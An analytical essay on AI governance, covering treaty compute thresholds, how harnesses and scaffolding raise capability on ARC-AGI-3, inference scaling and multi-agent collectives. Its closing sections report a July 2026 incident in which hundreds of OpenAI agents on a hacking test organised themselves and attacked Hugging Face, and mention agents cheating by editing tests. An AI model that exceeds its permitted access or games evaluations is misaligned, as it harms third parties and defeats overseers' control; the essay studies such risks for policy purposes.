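Any limit on operations will stop some harmless projects. A laboratory that needed 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model of protein structures would have to ask for an exception, and either the American or the Chinese government could veto it. MIRI notes that 16 H100s is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so some academic groups would have to move their chips.

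Scher and colleagues reply that the technical body could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and that ordinary AI services could continue. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and that the world would lose some benefits. They would rather set the limit too low and lose useful products, because a limit set too high could kill everyone. That justifies some caution, but it doesn't show that 10^24 is the right number, and they call their figures guesses.

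### Better algorithms

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from an analysis that MIRI itself published in December 2025. It suggests that the computing power needed to match an ability that a leading model already has might fall 60-fold a year. If it fell threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would still take about 10^25 two years later, well above the treaty's limit. If it fell 60-fold a year, matching that model would take about 3 × 10^22, an amount that inspectors could approve.

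Supporters reply that the research ban is meant to prevent this, and that developers could use a newly discovered method in a run above 10^22 operations only if it was on the approved list. The technical body would also test models from permitted runs and lower the limits if the models were improving. These measures might handle gradual progress, but a sudden advance would be harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved about two years of ordinary progress.

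### Existing chips and existing models

The treaty's drafters concede that the treaty would work only if nobody had yet trained a model that is dangerous to run. If such a model existed, governments would have to control running AI as well as training it. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research. They also considered destroying existing chips, to give other countries more time to react if one broke the treaty, but decided that monitoring was feasible and that people would lose too much by giving up the chips.

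That judgement is now less well supported. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research by August 2026. By then, roughly a thousand OpenAI agents had also attacked Hugging Face together. Neither case proves that existing models could create a superintelligence, but both involved models that the treaty would let their owners keep running. Scher and colleagues had warned that the treaty would become less adequate the longer governments waited, and that inspectors find it much harder to check what an AI is doing than whether someone is training a new one.

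If governments adopted the treaty today, they would probably need to add limits on running the most capable existing models. A limit on the chips that one operator may use for a single project would fit the treaty's methods best, because inspectors would already be in the data centres. But the inspectors would also have to work out which copies of a model belonged to the same project, and the treaty has no rule for that.

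## How much capability is added after training

The MIRI treaty would let people keep using existing models, and a ban on weights would let them use any model that had passed its test. Both policies are safe only if better software and more computing power cannot make a fixed set of weights much more capable than inspectors expected. Otherwise, inspectors have to test running systems and retest them whenever the software changes.

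### How scores rise while the weights stay the same

A language model takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and adds to it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights determine how the model responds to a given context. Without training the model further, developers can change what goes into the context, how often the software runs the model, which answers it keeps and what it does with them.

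A model has no record of its earlier work unless the scaffold puts one in its context. On a task that lasts for hours, the record grows too long, and the scaffold has to delete or shorten part of it. If it deletes the notes on what the agent tried an hour ago, the agent may try the same thing again.

Longer reasoning also works through the context, because every line the model writes becomes part of the input for the next line. A model that has to multiply 47 by 86 in one step may get it wrong. If it first writes down that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add the two numbers. Tools can take over a step altogether, so a model with a calculator wouldn't have to do the multiplication.

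Sampling many answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the extra answers help only if there is a way to pick out a good one. If the task is to write a program, a scaffold can run each candidate against a set of tests. Without a check, it can only choose at random, which succeeds no more often than a single attempt.

Another option is to run the model many times and take its most common answer. If the model is right in 40% of its attempts and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will almost always be the most common one in a large sample. But if the model makes the same mistake in 45% of its attempts, the most common answer will usually be that mistake.

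Checking intermediate steps can add even more on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all 50 right in only 36% of attempts. If the scaffold catches every failed step and lets the model retry it once, the success rate rises to 98%. Real checks miss some errors, and an agent can't always undo a mistake, so the actual gain would be smaller.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

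In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI, published two very different scores for one model on the same day. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by pressing keys and clicking. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful human takes divided by the number the AI took, squared, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%.

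Ten members of the public tried each game in the ARC-AGI-3 test, and at least two of them completed it without help. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model took the test in two harnesses.

ARC Prize compares different companies' models on equal terms by using the Standard harness, which gives them all the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve the game, but the model must choose which of its ideas to keep for later moves by writing them in its visible notes.

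The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code in its official tests, so the adapter's advantage doesn't come from added tools.

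ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
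| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every setting. Across the game-and-effort combinations that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. A certificate that limited only an operator's spending per task would therefore not have prevented the switch.

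OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely cause in July, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and a few brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning kept in context, so the test conditions differed from Sol's training.

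When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra also showed a gain. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted settings of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses made for the test but allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use.

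### A legal line at 80%

Any capability test that a ban relied on would have the same problem with harnesses as ARC-AGI-3. No bill bans AI that scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, and that would be a poor definition of superintelligence. ARC Prize says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that the benchmark's games lack the complexity of the real world.

An inspector using the Standard harness would find Astra lawful at 62.7%, while one using the adapter would find it illegal at 99.9%. All six Standard scores in the table are below 80% and all six adapter scores are above it, so the verdict depends on the harness and not on the reasoning effort. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, according to The Next Web. That much variation might matter for a model that scored 79%, but it can't explain a 37-point gap.

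If the statute regulated the model, it would have to specify a harness. OpenAI's lawyers could argue for the Standard harness because it treats every developer equally. A prosecutor could reply that the adapter uses documented features any paying developer can turn on, so Astra would be "easily modified" under almost any definition. If the statute regulated the system, a company that sold an agent with retained reasoning would break the law, while a competitor that left the setting off would not.

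Supporters of regulating the model can reasonably reply that the adapter added nothing to Astra, and that the Standard harness took away something it needed, like an exam in which candidates must hand in their rough work after every line. An inspector who followed the developer's recommended settings would have found the right score the first time. Following those settings fixes the test for existing software, but not for software written after the inspection.

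### Agents built around other companies' models

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the same test in July, the highest official score at the time. NVIDIA then ran the model inside similar software, its own agent system AVO, and scored 100% on the 25 public games, completing all 183 levels.

NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up the code that runs on its chips. In one project it ran for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a program. AVO keeps a lasting record of earlier attempts and results, and a supervisor program detects when progress stalls and redirects the agent to a different approach. AVO needed new connections to the test to play the games, but NVIDIA says the underlying agent stayed the same.

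NVIDIA warns against attributing the whole difference between 30% and 100% to AVO. The two runs used different reasoning settings and games. Public games are also weak evidence, because anyone can study them while designing a scaffold. To show this, ARC Prize published a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize is inconsistent about how hard the public games are. It describes them as easier than the private games in its paper, but as harder than the semi-private games it uses for official scores in its testing policy.

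In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 with three of the public games in mind, and ARC Prize then tested it on the full public set. The harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

Smaller changes have smaller effects. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) changed only the instruction about when an agent should stop and return control. The average score over 25 games rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and effort tested. The agents that scored higher also cost more to run, unlike Astra in its adapter.

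| Model | What changed | Before | After | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke harness | 0.0% | 97.1% | Variant of one public game |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke harness | 0.0% | 0.0% | Another game |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | 13.3% | 38.3% | Public |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system | About 30% | 100% | Semi-private before, public after |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 62.7% | 99.9% | Semi-private |

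This has also happened on tests other than ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, calls the "refinement loop" the year's defining theme. A refinement loop is software that keeps revising a solution to one task, using feedback on how well the last version worked. Some entrants built these loops around commercial AI products that they couldn't retrain.

ARC Prize discounts scores from specially built harnesses because those scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the software. That makes sense for a test of how general a model's intelligence is. But a ban is meant to prevent harm, and if a model and human-written software can together disable a power grid, the harm is the same whichever contributed more.

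### What researchers estimated in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to measure such gains, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their "post-training enhancements" include some light fine-tuning, which does change the weights. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, or how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it.

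To calculate the gain from an enhancement, a researcher takes a model trained with an amount of compute C and measures its test score with the enhancement. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach that score. The gain is C′ divided by C. If a model trained with 10^24 operations does as well with a search tool as a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations does without one, the search tool's gain is 5.

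Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some were above 20:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on some tests | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible next steps and learns from its failures | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
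| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest | More than 26 on a maths test | 200 times |

The agent uses the extra computing power while it runs. At each of up to eight steps, it generates five possible continuations and calls the model twice for each, once to write it and once to reflect on it, for a total of up to 80 calls. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training.

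These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, whose authors may have picked tests that suited their method. A high gain can simply mean that extra training does little for a particular test. One estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million for a combination of techniques on a maths test, and Davidson and colleagues described some of the method's figures as implausibly high. They also doubted that the gains from combined techniques multiply, but had too little data to check.

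Developers now train some of these techniques into their models. Step-by-step reasoning began as an instruction that users added to prompts, and by 2024 OpenAI had built it into o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. When they are, a test of the weights will measure the gain, but by then outside developers may have found new techniques that the test misses.

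Developers also now spend more on training after the main run. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, as on the main run. The 1% figure still describes what an outsider might spend on someone else's model.

The other change is that researchers can now test agents properly. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues often couldn't calculate a gain for an agent scaffold, because a bare model couldn't attempt the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 measures models with and without elaborate scaffolds, but its results are in percentage points, and Astra's 37 points don't convert into a factor that a legislator could apply to a training-compute threshold. The earlier example's safety factor of 30 for later improvements falls within the range of the 2023 estimates, which is weak support for using it in 2026.

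### Ord on inference scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI developers are shifting from larger training runs to more inference compute, and that this could undermine laws based on training. He first made the argument in February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, and developed it that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

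His report cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much compute for pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

The model run by the fleet in earlier sections took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. If the ratio held over two successive tenfold increases in inference, the combined hundredfold increase would improve performance as much as using 9 to 100 times as much computation in training. The model would then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and possibly above the American states' threshold, but the model's legal status wouldn't change.

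Ord expects extra inference compute to help most with work that takes people a long time or has answers that are easy to verify, such as some mathematics and programming. A company could also spend a thousand times more on inference for one hard problem than for an ordinary request. The same weights might then fall below a ban's threshold for most customers and above it for a customer with a large budget.

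Ord thinks some of the effects could be good. If each copy needed 100 times as much inference compute, a developer could run only a hundredth as many copies when training finished. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, giving governments time to study them before they spread. Stolen weights would be worth less because the thief would have to pay for all that computing power. But somebody who needed only a few answers, such as help with a biological weapon, could still afford them, and more models would be good enough to provide them.

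Ord distinguishes this from using inference during training, as when a developer trains a model on the best of its own answers. The gains would then be in the new model's weights, where a test could find them, but a threshold that counted only pre-training would miss them. He worries that developers might keep their best models private, so governments would know less about what the technology can do.

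### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a better model that probably took less computing power to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much pre-training compute as the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training.

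This estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more computing power overall, including experiments, because it projected that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for its next flagship model, once the company had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

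GPT-5 is evidence against using training compute to decide which models are dangerous, because a regulator that looked only at the final training run would have ranked it below GPT-4.5. It is little help in deciding whether to regulate models or systems, because OpenAI did the post-training before release. The improvements were in GPT-5's weights, so an inspector who tested the finished model would have found them.

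### Whether a margin can cover later gains

Testers try to get the best performance out of a model, which they call elicitation. But they work for a few weeks with the methods they know, while the public has years and will invent new ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. They recommend testing with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer, so that restrictions start before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if its model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

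ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how a buffer might perform. Suppose a regulator had learned in July that two settings almost tripled Sol's score. To enforce a limit of 80%, it might have divided that limit by three and banned any model that scored above about 27% in the Standard harness. This would have banned Opus 5, which scored 30.2% and later reached 100% on the public games with AVO. Astra would also have been banned. The buffer would have been right about both models, but it would have outlawed Opus 5 while Anthropic's customers were using it for ordinary work.

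Sol would have remained legal, since its official score was only 7.8%. It isn't clear whether that would have been correct. In a few limited trials on difficult games, NVIDIA also paired Sol with AVO, and Sol reached the same levels as Opus 5, in several cases faster. A full agent system might therefore raise Sol's score well above 38.3%, in which case a buffer based on two settings would have been too small. The Duke result is a bigger problem for any buffer of this kind, because no multiplier turns 0% into 97.1%.

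Later gains seem to have a limit. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining techniques, and think some gains, such as those from taking a vote among answers, may be one-time. Extra inference eventually stops helping on many tasks. A scaffold can greatly improve results on some tasks and do nothing for others, as when the Duke harness left one game at 0%. Changing one instruction added only a few points.

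A buffer measured on today's models may be too small for the models that matter most for a ban. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from enhancements than smaller ones. Models can also improve their own scaffolds. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

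Researchers have started to study whether models can improve their own harnesses. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tests this with controlled experiments on ARC-AGI-3. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), one version of an agent may change only its memory between attempts, while another may also change its skills and tools. In both cases the weights stay fixed. If models become good at this, they may soon be able to write better harnesses for themselves than testers write for them, and testers will have to let them try.

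Inspectors could at least avoid the mistake that the Standard harness would have led them to make. They could test every model with its developer's recommended settings and with a few strong independent agent systems, and use the highest score. This wouldn't be expensive for a large developer, since ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra in the table cost about $360,000 in total, a tiny part of what a leading model costs to train. The test would also have to be much harder than ARC-AGI-3, because a model that already scores 99.9% has almost no room to show further gain.

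### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from old models. Developers have published the weights of many models since 2023, and those weights haven't changed. Researchers could run these models with the best scaffolds of 2026 and compare the results with the scores developers reported at release. They would need new, secret test problems, so that nobody could design a scaffold around the answers, and would have to run the original setup on those problems too.

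The results would show how large a buffer inspectors would have needed, and whether it grew with the size of the model. If nine out of ten models gained less than the equivalent of ten times as much training, and larger models gained no more than smaller ones, a legislator could set a limit on the weights that included a buffer for later gains. If the gains were still growing two or three years after release, any limit on the weights would either ban many harmless models or miss some dangerous systems, so the law would have to cover the systems as well.

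Researchers could also vary only the budget, giving one model in one scaffold $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 for each task. If performance levelled off at $1,000 on many kinds of work, that would suggest a rich operator couldn't buy much more capability. A regulator could check the inspectors by giving one team a month to get the best out of a model and several other teams a year, then comparing their results.

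None of these experiments could rule out a new technique that works better than all earlier ones, as step-by-step reasoning did. They would also test models much weaker than a superintelligence, so a legislator would have to assume that the same limits apply to a model nobody has built.

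## Whether many fast copies can do what one cannot

An operator can get more out of a model without changing its scaffold, by running more copies or using faster hardware. The central question in Karnofsky's argument is how much the extra copies add. That depends mainly on whether anyone can check their answers and whether the work can be divided into parts.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

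Suppose one copy solves a problem 5% of the time, and a computer can check any answer, as it can with a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If 100 copies try the problem and succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so at least one succeeds about 99.4% of the time.

In general, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is each copy's chance of success. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this formula gives only an upper limit when s is an average over problems of different difficulty. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so many of the extra attempts go to problems the model almost never solves. The table shows four ways in which a model could average 5%:

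| How the 5% average arises | 1 copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 5% success rate | 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| Success rates vary smoothly between problems | 5% | 69% | 88% |
| Half the problems have a 10% rate, the rest 0% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| The model always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The second row assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for how proportions vary, and that two attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.1. Each tenfold increase in copies then cuts failures by nearly two-thirds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this slower improvement in real models, even though the failure rate on any single problem fell exponentially.

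OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that build visual software, Astra solved 11 of 29 game-programming tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt. Three independent attempts at that rate would have solved about 76% of the tasks at least once, but Astra solved only 62.1%. It solved ten tasks on all three attempts and 11 on none.

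A small number of tests can't distinguish a problem that a model never solves from one that it rarely solves. If an inspector runs a task five times and the model fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Yet an operator running 10,000 independent copies would almost certainly solve a problem that each copy has a 0.1% chance of solving.

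Checking each step helps a large group, just as it helps a single copy. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a copy gets each one right 5% of the time. The chance that one copy completes all ten is about one in ten trillion, so even a million copies working separately would almost certainly fail. But if 100 copies try each step, and a checker passes a correct result to the next step, they complete the task about 94% of the time. One copy with the same checker could also finish by retrying each step, after about 200 attempts on average, so in this example the extra copies mainly save time.

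### When nobody can check the answer

Legal advice and military strategy can't be checked automatically, so an operator may have to let the copies vote. Bay and Yearick find that the outcome of the vote settles within a few dozen attempts, and adding copies can't correct a shared mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among all 15 got only 84.3% right, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

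Copies of one model would probably share even more mistakes, since they have the same weights. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

An operator could use other AIs as judges, but their errors also overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for correlated opinions gives the equivalent number of independent judges by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × 0.21. Ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth fewer than five.

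A ban would therefore have to consider different kinds of work separately. A hacker learns immediately whether a break-in has worked, so running many copies can help a lot. A plan to overthrow a government can't be checked in the same way before somebody tries it, and a million copies could all favour the same bad plan.

### Dividing the work and running it faster

Copies can also split up one job. Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, gives the greatest speed-up this can achieve. If a share p of the work can be divided among n copies and the rest must happen in order, the copies finish at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as one copy would. If 10% of the work is sequential, ten copies are at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 copies are at most 9.2 times as fast. No number of copies can be more than ten times as fast, because the sequential part still takes a tenth of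 the original time.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. They gave each team 20 programming subtasks and varied how many depended on earlier ones. Teams gained the most speed when nearly all the subtasks were independent and almost none when most of them formed a chain. Even on the most divisible work, the speed-ups were generally below the law's limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of it.

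Faster hardware helps with the part that more copies can't shorten. A person's working year is about 2,000 hours. A copy that works 50 times as fast as a person and never stops would finish that work in 40 hours, and in a calendar year it would do 219 working years. The table applies both methods to a 2,000-hour project in which 200 hours of work must happen in order:

| Who does the project | Divisible work | Sequential work | Total time |
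|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at human speed | 1,800 hours | 200 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 100 copies at human speed | 18 hours | 200 hours | 218 hours |
| One copy at 50 times human speed | 36 hours | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| 100 copies at 50 times human speed | 22 minutes | 4 hours | About 4.4 hours |
| The same 100 copies, if the sequential work is a laboratory test | 22 minutes | 200 hours | About 200 hours |

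The last row shows why the type of work matters so much. Fast copies could do a year of mathematics or programming in an afternoon, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow. The calculation also assumes that a copy keeps making progress for as long as it runs, which needs to be tested experimentally.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one of the best-known successes for agent teams, a system in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to several subagents. With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. Asked to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched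 slowly and failed.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more tokens. Anthropic found that its single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. It wrote that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens". In a separate browsing test, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for teams of agents at the time, because fewer of their parts could run in parallel.

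*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task set. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and an aggregator combined their results. The others had a manager, direct discussion among the agents, or both. A team and a single agent had the same total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer.

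| Task set | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software engineering | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a manager could send agents to different sources at once, and the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The Minecraft tasks required a few moves in the right order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, and used up its budget discussing steps that one agent could do immediately.

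Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This should not reassure a regulator much, because a single copy would probably score low on the superhuman tasks that a ban is about. But a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that adding agents will help much. On web research, the single agent scored only 31.8%, and the best team added less than three percentage points.

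Other studies with matched budgets also found little benefit from teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agents did as well or better. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a team with specialised roles only tied with a single agent at 73.9%, even with two to three times as much computing power.

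Teams can also fail to use their best member's expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that self-organising teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert, even when the teams were told who the expert was. The agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams compromised more.

### Ten teams of ten

The strongest evidence for collectives comes from tasks that can be scored automatically. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 such tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical theorem and exploiting a known browser flaw. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a relatively small model, and worked for 12 hours. The researchers compared the best result from 100 agents working separately with the best from ten teams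 of ten, whose members shared a forum and had no manager.

The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average. On the theorem, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the average team scored 23.2 and the best team scored 54.8. Cooperation therefore achieved what the same number of separate attempts did not.

Wang and colleagues compared a single team of 100 agents with ten teams of ten on four tasks, and the single team did worse on all four. On two of them, it also did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately. Large groups tend to settle on one approach too early. In one small team, six of eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying like this speeds up progress at first, but in a large team it leaves 100 agents improving the same idea.

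A team of ten agents also did worse with a manager than without one, whereas Kim and colleagues got their best results on financial tasks from teams with managers. The tasks probably explain the difference. When an automatic scorer shows agents which ideas work, a manager mostly slows them down. Without a scorer, a manager can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer.

The study also tested whether one agent could replace a team by working longer. On a machine-learning task, doubling the session from six hours to 12 raised an agent's average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points with the same computing power. The test covered one model on one task, but it suggests that current agents would waste much of the 219 working years that a fast copy could fit into one year.

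Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and one to five for each larger team size. They also note that without an automatic scorer, choosing the best team would itself be a problem. Still, they warn that tests of single agents "may understate what parallel teams can do".

### 1,200 agents on one message board

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the largest documented case of agents organising themselves. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a very hard hacking test, and meant them to work alone. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack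 on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed the figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of roughly ten a minute, or nearly 60 per agent. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic was about the attack.

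The agents divided up the work without instructions from OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents looking for software weaknesses, others searching for passwords, and others handling communication. The agent that started the board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. In the investigators' random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to the successor.

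Some agents persuaded others that were running out of budget to risk their own tasks in experiments that might help the group. A lone agent can't do this, because if it breaks its own workspace it can't use what it learns. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI likewise wrote that sharing work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

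Both statements are judgements, since nobody has given one agent the group's combined budget and compared the results. The group was also inefficient. Agents duplicated each other's work, and one complained that others were blocking a shared queue with their programs and ignoring requests to pause. The agents developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to prevent this, with mixed success. Most of the 700 agents also shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score the test. They spent days trying to pass a check that the scorer never made, which did nothing for their scores.

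### Whether tests of single agents had predicted it

No published test of a single agent had predicted a group like this. ExploitGym gave each agent its own task and scored it separately. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An inspector reading the results would have seen the failures but no sign that agents might join forces when they couldn't solve a task.

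Before the investigation, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she had imagined a few agents escaping separately, or several subagents of one original agent. She lists scale first among five things she got wrong. Six months earlier, the typical publicly documented cheating case involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up its answers.

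OpenAI had warnings, but they came from watching agents run alongside each other. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and one of OpenAI's teams saw message-board activity later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another improvised board, and they decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Managers who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant the board was.

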